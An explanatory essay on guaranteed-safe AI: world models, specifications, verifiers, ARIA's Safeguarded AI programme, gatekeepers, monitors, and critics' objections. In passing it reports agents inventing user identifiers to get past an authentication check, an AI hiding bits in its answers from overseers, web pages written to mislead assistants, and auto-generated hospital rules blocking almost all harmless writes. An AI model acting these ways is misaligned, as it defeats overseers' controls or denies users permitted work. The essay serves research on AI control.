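Under this definition, an AI system is guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee of its safety. Each component has to meet a condition:

- The specification expresses which risks society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier guarantees that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes exact with unlimited computing time.
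- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of caution.

The formal version describes the AI system as a policy, a rule for choosing actions:

```
policy         π : past observations and actions → probabilities for the next action
world model    m : state and action → a set of probability distributions
                   over the next state and observation
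specification  ψ : policy and world model → a number from 0 to 1
verifier       V : policy and world model → a range for the value of ψ
```

The system is guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in a permitted set. For example, if *ψ* is the probability of a serious accident within a year, the permitted set might be all probabilities below one in a million.

The world model lets us write a specification about outcomes. Without one, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, such as whether small pixel changes alter an image's label. Dalrymple and colleagues also think a world model may be easier to understand than the AI system, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

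### From no guarantee to the strongest

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components on a separate scale, by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A level 5 world model is therefore not comparable to a level 5 verifier.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
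| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Natural language that a black-box AI system interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formulas for limited properties | Test templates with random details |
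| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical formulas in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formulas that AI wrote and people audited part by part | Automated search that also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
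| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in every context | Sampling that would cover every input and tries likely failures first |
| 8 | | | Sampling with a known limit on what it has missed so far |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | | | A level 9 guarantee with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which rules out every kind of testing that developers use today. The braking car has a level 9 verifier and a level 3 specification. Dalrymple and colleagues put world models that engineers write by hand at level 4 or 5, but by their definitions the car's model fits level 3 better, because nobody has proved that its equations follow from the laws of physics.

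A specification at any level has to be one that a system can satisfy completely. A system that must produce as much electricity as possible can always do better by doing something more extreme, whereas one that only has to keep the voltage within certain limits gains nothing more once it does so.

### Proofs that software carries with it

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed a stronger version, in which the only powerful AI anyone deploys is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for simpler properties. The computer checks the proof before running the code, so the computer's owner doesn't have to trust the programmer.

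Tegmark and Omohundro expect that these programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would still do the learning, and other AI tools would then translate what the networks learned into ordinary code with a proof. People would control the specifications with AI's help, and no AI system would write the proof checker. The translation into code is probably the least certain step, since Gross and colleagues could not fully explain even single-layer networks.

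The plan also calls for provably compliant hardware, which checks for the required proofs before it acts. Tegmark and Omohundro describe how such hardware could stop a terrorist group that wants to spread a virus. Graphics chips would not run an uncertified design program, DNA synthesisers would not make the sequence, and drones would not take off.

An attacker might open the device and tamper with it. Tegmark and Omohundro want tampering to erase the device's secret keys, but they leave it to future research to prove that sensors would detect every possible attack. HACMS, by comparison, assumed that its hardware was correct.

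*Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* starts its argument from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models has a proof. If a system has no safety proof, the argument goes, there must be a way to make it unsafe, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. That is correct for a formal model of the system, but the proof may be too long to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

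### How a gatekeeper decides

A less drastic design puts a gatekeeper between an AI system and the world. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, made it the centre of a research programme for ARIA, the British research agency. AI systems first help experts write a world model and a specification, and people audit both. The gatekeeper then works as follows:

1. The AI system proposes an action, a plan or a whole controller.
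2. The gatekeeper uses the world model to work out what could happen as a result.
3. It calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm, counting only harm that would not have happened if the AI system had done nothing.
4. An AI system writes a certificate, an argument for this limit that a simple, verified program can check.
5. If the certificate passes and the limit is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a backup policy takes over, which performs less well but is safe in more situations.

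During operation, a monitor also checks whether incoming data still fit the world model.

Suppose a gatekeeper supervises the braking car, which is 52 m from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s. The car's neural network proposes to accelerate for one more control cycle. After that cycle, the car could still stop in time on a dry road (*b* = 5 m/s²), but on a wet road (*b* = 4 m/s²) it would hit the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s. Braking immediately would be safe on either road.

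If the world model gives a 0.1% chance that the road is wet, the chance of a crash is also 0.1%. If the weather data only justify a range from 0.1% to 5%, the gatekeeper has to use 5%. If nobody can justify any probability, it has to treat the road as wet. This is why the formal definition lets a world model return a set of distributions. If the specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, the gatekeeper would reject the action in all three cases, and the car would brake.

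If the designers defined harm by comparison with doing nothing, a crash after accelerating wouldn't count as harm, because the car would have hit the obstacle anyway if it had continued at 20 m/s. They would have to compare each action with braking instead.

If a gatekeeper checks individual actions, developers can replace the AI system behind it without losing the guarantee, as with the monitors for learned controllers. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind. The theorem uses logs of an agent's environment to put an upper bound on the probability that any controller behind a given filter reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps. The bound holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99%, but only if the logs represent the environment in which the agent will work.

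Requiring a certificate means accepting that the gatekeeper will also reject some harmless actions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without blocking some harmless ones.

### Matching the components to a hybrid-system proof

Most parts of these proposals have a counterpart in the work on trains, cars and robots:

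| Guaranteed-safe AI | Hybrid-system proof | Braking car |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Controller in the hybrid program | Choice between braking and accelerating |
| World model | Physics in the hybrid program | *x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a* |
| Safety specification | Safety condition | *x* ≤ *m* |
| Verifier | Prover | KeYmaera X |
| Certificate | Proof, including the invariant | *v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*) ∧ *v* ≥ 0 |
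| Check on a proposed action | Controller monitor | Guard for accelerating |
| Check on the world model | Model monitor | Comparison of measured and predicted speed |
| Backup policy | Fallback | Full braking |

Even the modelling of human behaviour has a partial counterpart in proofs about cyber-physical systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours, all of which the proof has to cover. Platzer treats the driver of the car in front the same way.

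Other parts have no counterpart in the proofs described so far:

- **Probabilities over rival world models.** Fulton and Platzer's learner also kept several candidate models, but it avoided any action that was unsafe under one of them, however unlikely that model was.
- **An accepted probability of harm.** A safety theorem in dL covers every run of the model, so it leaves no room for a small risk.
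- **Comparison with another course of events.** The car's safety claim concerns what the car does, not whether the same accident would have happened without its software.
- **Concepts that a network defines.** A level 4 specification might rely on a neural network to recognise an injured person, and the guarantee then depends on that network.
- **Public agreement on risk.** In the robot study, the researchers chose the four versions of safety themselves.

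Using probabilities makes a gatekeeper less cautious, since it no longer has to guard against every remote possibility, but somebody has to justify those probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a world model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *p* at each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. For 99.9% confidence in an hour's driving, *p*, the chance of a modelling error at each step, can be no more than about 1 in 36 million. To establish such a low rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of driving without a modelling error, even if errors at different steps were independent.

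### ARIA's changing plans

Dalrymple's first thesis for ARIA, from February 2024, divided the work into three areas: a platform for models, specifications and proofs; machine learning; and applications. He aimed for world models at levels 2 to 4 and for verifiers mostly at levels 7 to 9. The programme was meant to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one valuable domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

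He hoped that a successful demonstration would also change how AI developers and governments compete. He argued that it could become rational for them to agree to the safe route if it took less than 15 years and offered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. By April 2025, nine teams were due to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

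In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, for which it had planned to give £18m to a single organisation. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the leading AI models had exceeded his expectations all year. He now expected many of the capabilities the money was meant to develop to arrive anyway, so ARIA decided to build a broader set of tools for those models to use.

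ARIA then also dropped its planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, which was meant to show a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this turned out to be wrong.

Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, after succeeding Dalrymple as director. The £18m went to tooling. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and moving on to cyber-physical systems, such as energy and transport, as the tools matured. Gatekeepers could still be part of the plan, since one possible later product is a controller with a runtime monitor and a backup.

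Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. The call for proposals from ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) covers only attacks that consist of sending data to a computer, which it estimates cause 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. It excludes, for example, deceiving employees and physical attacks on hardware. A world model for the attacks it covers mainly has to describe processors and software rather than a physical environment, which was the hardest part of the original plan. Success would therefore show that AI-written proofs can protect important software from expert attackers, but not that a gatekeeper can limit the harm an AI system causes on a power grid.

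### Where the programme expects trust to end up

Ammann expects AI systems to write most of the proofs, and concludes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to inspect both, such as tools that point out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Ammann also wants outsiders to be able to confirm that a proof is about the system in front of them. Platzer's renamed bouncing-ball file shows how easily a proof can be about a different system.

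ARIA warns in its call for proposals that a specification may be incomplete, that a description of the attackers may miss real attacks, and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail. It therefore planned to have an independent red team attack each project's software. In each eight-week cycle, the developers would build and verify for six weeks, the red team would attack for one, and the developers would spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing their next target. This resembles the HACMS tests, but the attackers would get one week instead of six.

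So far, the programme has mostly produced foundational theory. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, ranging from string diagrams to certificates for random processes. According to ARIA's page of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*, the projects are meant to jointly produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and certificates. Ammann still described that definition as a goal in May 2026. Two of the funded researchers, Capucci and Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining Lyapunov functions from separate components.

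The programme's web page describes the results of only one applications team, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses for the technology. This modelling and specification work is useful, but it has not yet produced a controller with a proved limit on harm.

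ARIA has since awarded £22m to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. The first teams were due to start in September 2026, so by early December they could have completed at most one eight-week cycle. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

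## Which lessons carry over to AI, and where do they fail?

The methods that worked for trains and cars relied on favourable conditions that many AI systems don't meet. Two cases show how much this matters. In the narrow case, an AI system dispatches a power grid, deciding every few minutes how much each power station generates and which lines to use. In the broad case, a general assistant reads its user's email, browses the web, runs code and spends money.

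| Condition | Trains and cars | Grid dispatcher | Internet assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Yes | Yes for currents and frequency, less so for weather and demand | No equations for people or websites |
| Few variables | Around 7 to 15 | Thousands | No fixed list |
| Simple idea of harm | Passing a certain point | Overloaded lines, wrong frequency, blackouts | Depends on who is affected and how |
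| Safe stopped state | Yes | No, because customers need power | Often, but not halfway through a task |
| Nobody searches for gaps | Mostly | Mostly, apart from hackers | No, attackers write web pages to mislead it |

### A proved envelope around an unproved controller

The braking car's guard works for any driver, and a power grid can have a similar guard. European grids run at 50 Hz, and their generators store energy in their rotation. If a power station fails, the remaining generators supply the missing power from this stored energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls until reserves take over.

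Suppose the grid loses *L* gigawatts, the reserves replace all of it after *T* seconds, and the remaining generators store *E* gigawatt-seconds. The frequency then falls by about 50*LT*/(2*E*) Hz. If it may fall by at most 0.5 Hz, the guard is:

```
E ≥ 50LT
```

For a loss of 1 GW and a delay of 4 seconds, the generators must store at least 200 gigawatt-seconds. If the AI system replaced some of them with solar panels, which have no rotating parts, and the stored energy *E* fell to 150 gigawatt-seconds, the same failure would lower the frequency by 0.67 Hz. A gatekeeper can reject that schedule without any information about the AI system that produced it.

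Real grids need many more guards, since each line must also stay below its limit when another line fails. Switching just 20 lines on or off gives about a million possible configurations. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) cites this large number of combinations and the serious consequences of mistakes as the reasons safe-learning methods with theoretical guarantees are hard to apply directly to grids. But a gatekeeper only has to check the configuration that the AI system proposes. For a grid with 5,000 lines, that takes 5,000 calculations, one for each line that might fail.

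The lack of a safe stopped state is a bigger problem, because switching off a grid causes the harm the guard should prevent. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests checking a condition that is easier to verify than permanent safety. The gatekeeper looks at least two steps ahead and lets the AI system continue only while a simpler backup controller could still return the controlled system to safety. For the grid, the backup could be the dispatch software operators use today. Somebody still has to prove that this software can bring the grid back to safety from every state the gatekeeper allows, including states no human dispatcher would have chosen.

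Engineers can prove that the assistant stays within a safety envelope wherever they can define the harm precisely. A payment service that keeps a running total can ensure that the assistant never spends more than £100, whatever the model outputs. But an assistant that stays within its budget and file permissions can still send a cruel email or give bad medical advice, and nobody has a formula that defines either harm.

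An assistant can usually refuse to act without causing harm, which is an advantage over the grid. Refusing partway through a task can still cause harm, for example if a gatekeeper intervenes after the assistant has cancelled one flight and before it has booked another.

A blocked assistant may also look for another way to do what the gatekeeper refused. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents based on large language models. In one of them, a filter blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. These figures come from a single study of customer transactions, so they may not apply elsewhere.

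The same review describes Agent-C, a system that replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one instead of only refusing. With it, GPT-5 followed the rules in 100% of cases, up from 83.7%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The fallback therefore seems to matter as much for an assistant as for a car.

### Writing assumptions into the theorem

Engineers could include sensor error in the water tank's theorem because they could measure the sensor. The grid's guard contains similar quantities, *L* and *T*, and a reader can question both. For example, 1 GW may not be the largest sudden loss. If a storm disconnects two 1 GW power stations at once, the frequency falls twice as much.

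Electricity demand depends on people, but the dispatcher only needs to know their total use. Suppose a million households use 1 kW each on average, and each varies independently by about 1 kW. Their total is then about 1 GW and typically varies by only 1 MW, or 0.1%. Independence is the weak assumption, because it fails when many households put the kettle on at half-time in a televised match.

An assistant often deals with one person at a time, so such averaging doesn't help. Ammann agrees that the approach suits these problems poorly. A theorem that an email won't upset its recipient would need a limit on how that person might react, and any limit wide enough to be true would probably rule out most emails.

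A safety proof can avoid doubtful assumptions about how well the assistant resists manipulation. Engineers can assume that any web page might cause the model to propose any action, and then prove that the assistant's permissions still prevent certain kinds of damage. The HACMS researchers did much the same when they gave the attackers full control of the camera application's Linux system.

### Monitoring the model

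A grid monitor can compare measured and predicted frequency, as the car's monitor does with speed. If the generators store 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy and the grid loses 1 GW, the frequency should start to fall at 0.125 Hz per second. If it falls at 0.2 Hz per second, the generators store only 125 gigawatt-seconds, and the total drop will be 0.8 Hz rather than 0.5 Hz.

As with the wet road, the alarm comes when the grid already depends on the wrong value. Operators could learn the true value earlier by making a small, deliberate change in generation and watching the frequency.

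An equivalent monitor for the assistant would need a model that predicts the next email or web page narrowly enough that an unexpected one would be evidence that the model no longer fits. No such model exists for the open internet. Engineers can still monitor whether each action follows the rules, but this is only a controller monitor, and it would not detect that the world had stopped matching the assumptions behind those rules.

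Some researchers learn a statistical model of the agent instead. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which estimates from past runs how likely an agent is to break a rule soon. It reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in household agents, and in simulated or recorded driving it could warn of a violation up to 39 seconds ahead. However, an attacker can choose situations unlike the past runs. Across the studies in the review, runtime monitors' guarantees covered only single steps or short periods.

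### Proving components separately

Splitting the train system worked because the train and its radio controller affect each other only through a few messages. On a power grid, every generator affects the shared frequency, which violates Müller and colleagues' condition on shared variables.

A contract can still work if it limits each region's influence on the frequency. For example, one region could guarantee that it never suddenly loses more than 0.6 GW, and another could guarantee the same for 0.4 GW. A grid that stores 200 gigawatt-seconds in total would then survive both losses happening together. Each region could change its power stations without affecting the other's proof, as long as it stayed within its limit and the total stored energy stayed high enough.

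Tools that are safe on their own may be dangerous when an assistant combines them. Reading a private file and opening a web page are each harmless, but an assistant that can do both can send the file's contents to a stranger by putting them in the page's address. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses logical rules that mark data as secret or untrusted and apply the same marks to any data derived from it.

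This method is sound if the marks reach everything the data might have influenced. For a language model, that could be every sentence it writes after reading the file. The gatekeeper would then have to block most of the assistant's later messages or let someone remove the marks, and the proof doesn't cover that person's judgement. Starting a fresh copy of the assistant for each task can limit the problem, because fewer secrets are then in its memory.

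Dantas and colleagues point out that when several agents work together, checking each one alone misses collusion, failures that spread, and trust that one agent passes on to another. The contracts for trains and cars limited numbers such as speed and distance, but agents exchange ordinary language, so their contracts would have to specify what a message may cause the agent reading it to do.

### Turning instructions into formal rules

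As proofs take less effort to produce, specification takes up a growing share of the remaining work, both for cyber-physical systems and for AI. Researchers are trying to automate specification too, and their results depend heavily on how limited the language is.

Commands to a robot are relatively easy to state formally. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that translates commands such as "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" into temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. One version of the program answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, then assembles the formula from the answers instead of writing it word by word.

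Every formula it produces is therefore well formed. On a new set of commands for a mine rover, the researchers' translators made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model tested. The program is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. A grid dispatcher's instructions have a similarly small vocabulary of lines, power stations and limits, so the method would probably work there too.

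A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning, for instance if the program wrongly chooses parking lot 3. Schön and colleagues can check automatically whether the translation and the correct answer are equivalent formulas, because both use the same fixed list of places.

This test may not be possible with more open language. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) takes the names in its formulas from each request rather than from a fixed model. Two correct translations might use different names for the same thing, with no common model in which to compare them. The paper therefore uses other language models to judge whether the meaning is the same, and compares those judgements with an expert audit.

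Older results show that formulas often pass checks on their form and are still wrong. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose output was well formed in 93.7% of cases but correct in only 27.8%. 86.2% of the formulas were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed all these checks were wrong. The general-purpose models in the comparison did worse, but they date from 2024. Newer models probably make far fewer mistakes, but the same checks would still miss the ones they make.

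Many rules for agents are simpler than these formulas. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a translator that turned 607 policies into rules an operating system can enforce. The translation took 34 minutes and cost about $17 in total. A software engineer would cost an estimated $11 per rule. Two language models checked every translation, and people reviewed 100 of them. Most of the policies were structurally simple, which partly explains the low cost.

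### The hospital agent that could hardly write

A test with medical records shows how strict rules can be mistaken for successful ones. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, started from an 88-rule policy for agents that read and update patient records. Earlier researchers had written the policy with GPT-5.2's help and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had a language model translate the policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, and another language model judged the meaning.

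They then replayed recorded runs of agents through the new rules. In harmless tasks, agents tried to write to a record in 259 runs, and the rules blocked 253 of them. Mondl and colleagues present this high rate as a strength, because it counts violations that the 23 hand-coded rules had missed. But if a hospital switched on these rules, the agents could hardly update any records. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before each write.

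The rules may still be right. A hospital may well want an agent to ask before it changes a record, and agents built to ask might complete many of the tasks. The replayed runs can't show whether they would, because the agents in them had no chance to respond to the rules. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protection that gets in the way too much.

Missing rules are harder to notice than strict ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends checking that at least one formal rule covers each written requirement. It also points out that enforcement can't recover a condition the policy leaves out. Grid engineers have decades of blackout investigations to remind them of conditions they might forget. General assistants are new, and users keep giving them tasks that no rule writer anticipated.

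### The critics and the replies

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of software-testing tools, support formal verification of ordinary software but think advocates of guaranteed-safe AI promise far too much. Dickson wrote *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in 2024, and Hatfield-Dodds gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann's post responds to both, and Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds continued the argument in the comments.

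**Proofs are about models.** Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified properties of the lander's software, but they proved nothing about the descent itself. In one analysis he cites, software accounted for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%. Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model needs to be cautious rather than exact. For example, you can know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without being able to predict its exact value.

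The work on trains and cars supports Ammann on this point, because a useful proof needed only a range of braking rates. Dickson is right that no real machine has a guarantee free of assumptions, but railways don't need one. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that anyone can find models for harder problems that are both cautious and useful, and he asks for a demonstration. His challenge is still unmet, because ARIA's programme has not yet produced a controller with a proved limit on harm.

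**The world is too complex to model.** Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesisers that provably can't make dangerous sequences. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the human body's 36 trillion cells for years, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

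Omohundro replies that he meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to judge which DNA is safe. The board would approve a list of sequences, and the synthesiser would provably make nothing else. That theorem is much easier to prove, but the board still has to work out which sequences are safe, and the synthesiser can't make any new sequence until the board approves it.

Ammann suggests a wider test, which checks whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only one kind of harm, and Dickson had already mentioned another, in which someone could insert the DNA directly into a cell.

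Even a perfect model can't predict what will happen without data on the initial state of the world. To show how hard that state is to measure, Dickson cites a project that took years to map a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann again proposes using ranges instead of exact values. This works for the grid, where instruments measure power and frequency continuously. But for an assistant that might manipulate its user, nobody knows which measurements of the user would be enough.

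**Neural networks are too large to verify.** Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model has billions of parameters. He adds that verifiers often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make their conclusions wrong. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, and propose verifying a network's outputs instead of the network. Tegmark hopes to go further by turning what a network has learned into ordinary code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. His team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls it a toy example, and addition has an unusually clear specification.

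Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the work to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather list the possible threats and examine them directly. Ammann replies that every approach to safety makes assumptions, and that a formal model at least makes them visible. For the grid, a model adds a lot to a list of threats because it shows how large a reserve each threat requires. For the assistant, a list may be nearly as good as a model, since there are few equations to put the threats into.

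Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a runtime monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is his weakest argument, because the monitor checks the assumptions that the guarantee depends on, as it did for the water tank.

**A clever AI could hide information in its answer.** Ammann suggests accepting an answer only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit of hidden information. If 1,024 grid schedules are equally good, the AI's choice among them could carry 10 bits, but a fixed rule for breaking ties would remove that choice. A ten-sentence email with two possible wordings for each sentence also has 1,024 versions. Real emails have far more, and no rule determines which version is the only correct one.

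Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but thought that major help with serious AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all, and so too late. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries now make this look too pessimistic for software. Dickson may still be right about modelling physical systems, where there is little evidence either way.

Some advocates want AI systems that only answer formal questions and never act. Hatfield-Dodds replies that anyone can turn such a tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries the tool for the next action and carries it out. Omohundro proposes protecting infrastructure instead. If the payment system, the DNA synthesiser and the grid all require a proof before they act, it matters less who or what sends the request. This goal is narrower than making an AI system safe everywhere, and it doesn't protect people from harm that doesn't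 depend on that infrastructure, such as persuasion.

Ammann considers the approach a good fit for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, and about powerful general AI when arguing that they are necessary. That criticism is fair to Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan covers every powerful AI system, but less fair to Ammann, who argues that safer infrastructure would reduce the damage from AI systems that have no guarantee.

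### Two impossibility results

Two papers from 2026 argue that no verifier can recognise all safe behaviour. Both use ideas much older than AI, but the papers differ a lot in what they establish.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures how much information a piece of data contains by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very short program, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly don't. Hasan writes an AI system's input, its output and the policy as one string *x*. The theorem then says that, for any sound proof system, there is a size beyond which it can never prove this statement:

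```
x complies with the policy  AND  the shortest program for x is longer than n
```

To see why, suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large *n*. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found one for a given *n*, and print the *x* in it. For *n* = 1,000,000, this program needs only about 20 bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for the search. So *x* has a short program, which contradicts the statement.

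This theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Hasan's stronger conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The claim that the proof system can't prove is the one about *n*, which a safety case doesn't need. Suppose someone gives the braking car's position to a million random decimal places. A computer can still work out whether the guard holds, and that calculation is a proof, even though the computer can't prove that the digits have no shorter description.

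Hasan sensibly recommends attaching a separate proof to each output, but this contradicts the stronger conclusion. A fixed checker has to accept each of those proofs, so the method would also fail on any compliant case that had no proof.

A result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) matters more for an assistant that writes code. The paper considers a gatekeeper that reads each program and decides whether it may run, basing each decision on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that no such gatekeeper can certify exactly the programs that never perform a forbidden action.

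One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. In general, a perfect gatekeeper would solve the halting problem, by much the same argument as for hybrid systems.

Watching a program can show that it has broken the rule, but can't show that it never will. If the requirement is that the program's published output doesn't depend on a secret, or that the program eventually answers every request, watching may not be enough to confirm even a violation.

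A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it before the limit is wrong.

### Proofs for systems designed to have them

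These results are about all possible programs, but an engineer needs a proof about only one system and can change that system until a proof exists. KeYmaera proved the braking car safe even though the general problem is undecidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue similarly in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard, but that models can be built from operations already proved to meet it. They conclude that alignment should come from the architecture rather than from a later check.

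Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can still work, but it needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Other programs may be on the list or not. Linux already has such a gatekeeper for eBPF extensions, small programs that run inside the operating system's kernel. It accepts only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

The grid dispatcher largely avoids the problem because it submits a schedule of numbers instead of a program. A schedule has a fixed length and can't query the gatekeeper for its verdict. The assistant can avoid the problem too, for example by writing its code in a restricted language without unlimited loops, but it is unclear how much useful work that restriction would prevent. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny models, a very crude rule accepted 72% of the safe three-state models but only 47% of the safe five-state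 ones, though better rules would accept more.

How a requirement is written also affects how easy it is to certify. Pérez-Acle recommends requiring something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. For an assistant, "get the user's approval before the first payment" has this form, but "get approval before every payment" doesn't, because the program could always make another payment later. A payment service can enforce the second rule by checking for approval each time.

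Ordinary programs seldom cause these difficulties. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. But when he wrote programs to defeat each checker, every checker that stopped early was wrong every time.

The designers of an assistant that works on the internet have to expect programs of this second kind. A gatekeeper that rejects whatever it can't prove safe will reject them, so an attacker can waste its computing time but can't get a forbidden action past it. The attacker would do better to look for a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid.

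## What must a safety case add to a proof?

Suppose engineers have proved that a payment service never approves more than £100 in total, whatever an AI assistant requests. The user wants to know whether the assistant could cost them more than £100, which is a slightly different question. A safety case has to connect the proof to that question.

### From the theorem to the user's money

The theorem applies to the real payment service only if the model of it is accurate. To reach a conclusion about the user's money, the case needs other claims as well, each with its own evidence:

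| Claim | Possible evidence | Who can provide it | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved payments never total more than £100 | The proof | Developer | The service's code changes |
| The assistant has no other way to pay | Review of its permissions, attempted attacks | Operator and outside testers | The assistant gets a new tool |
| The running total survives a crash | Tests that cut the power | Developer | The database changes |
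| The bank charges exactly the approved amount | Contract, past statements | Bank | The bank introduces new fees |
| The installed program is the one in the proof | Comparison of the two files | Operator or assessor | Every new release |
| A loss of £100 is acceptable | The user's decision | User | The user's finances change |

The claim that the assistant has no other way to pay is probably the weakest. If the assistant can read a saved card number, it could type the number into a shop's website, and the payment would never pass through the proved service.

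### A bound on the probability of harm

Let *A* mean that every assumption holds. Harm can happen either when *A* is true or when it is false, so:

```
P(harm)  =  P(harm and A) + P(harm and not A)
         ≤  P(harm and A) + P(not A)
```

The second line follows because "harm and not *A*" can't be more likely than "not *A*". A proof addresses only the first term, which is zero if *A* includes everything the proof relies on and the theorem rules out the harm in question. The other term is the probability that some assumption fails, and proving the same theorem again with a better prover would barely reduce it.

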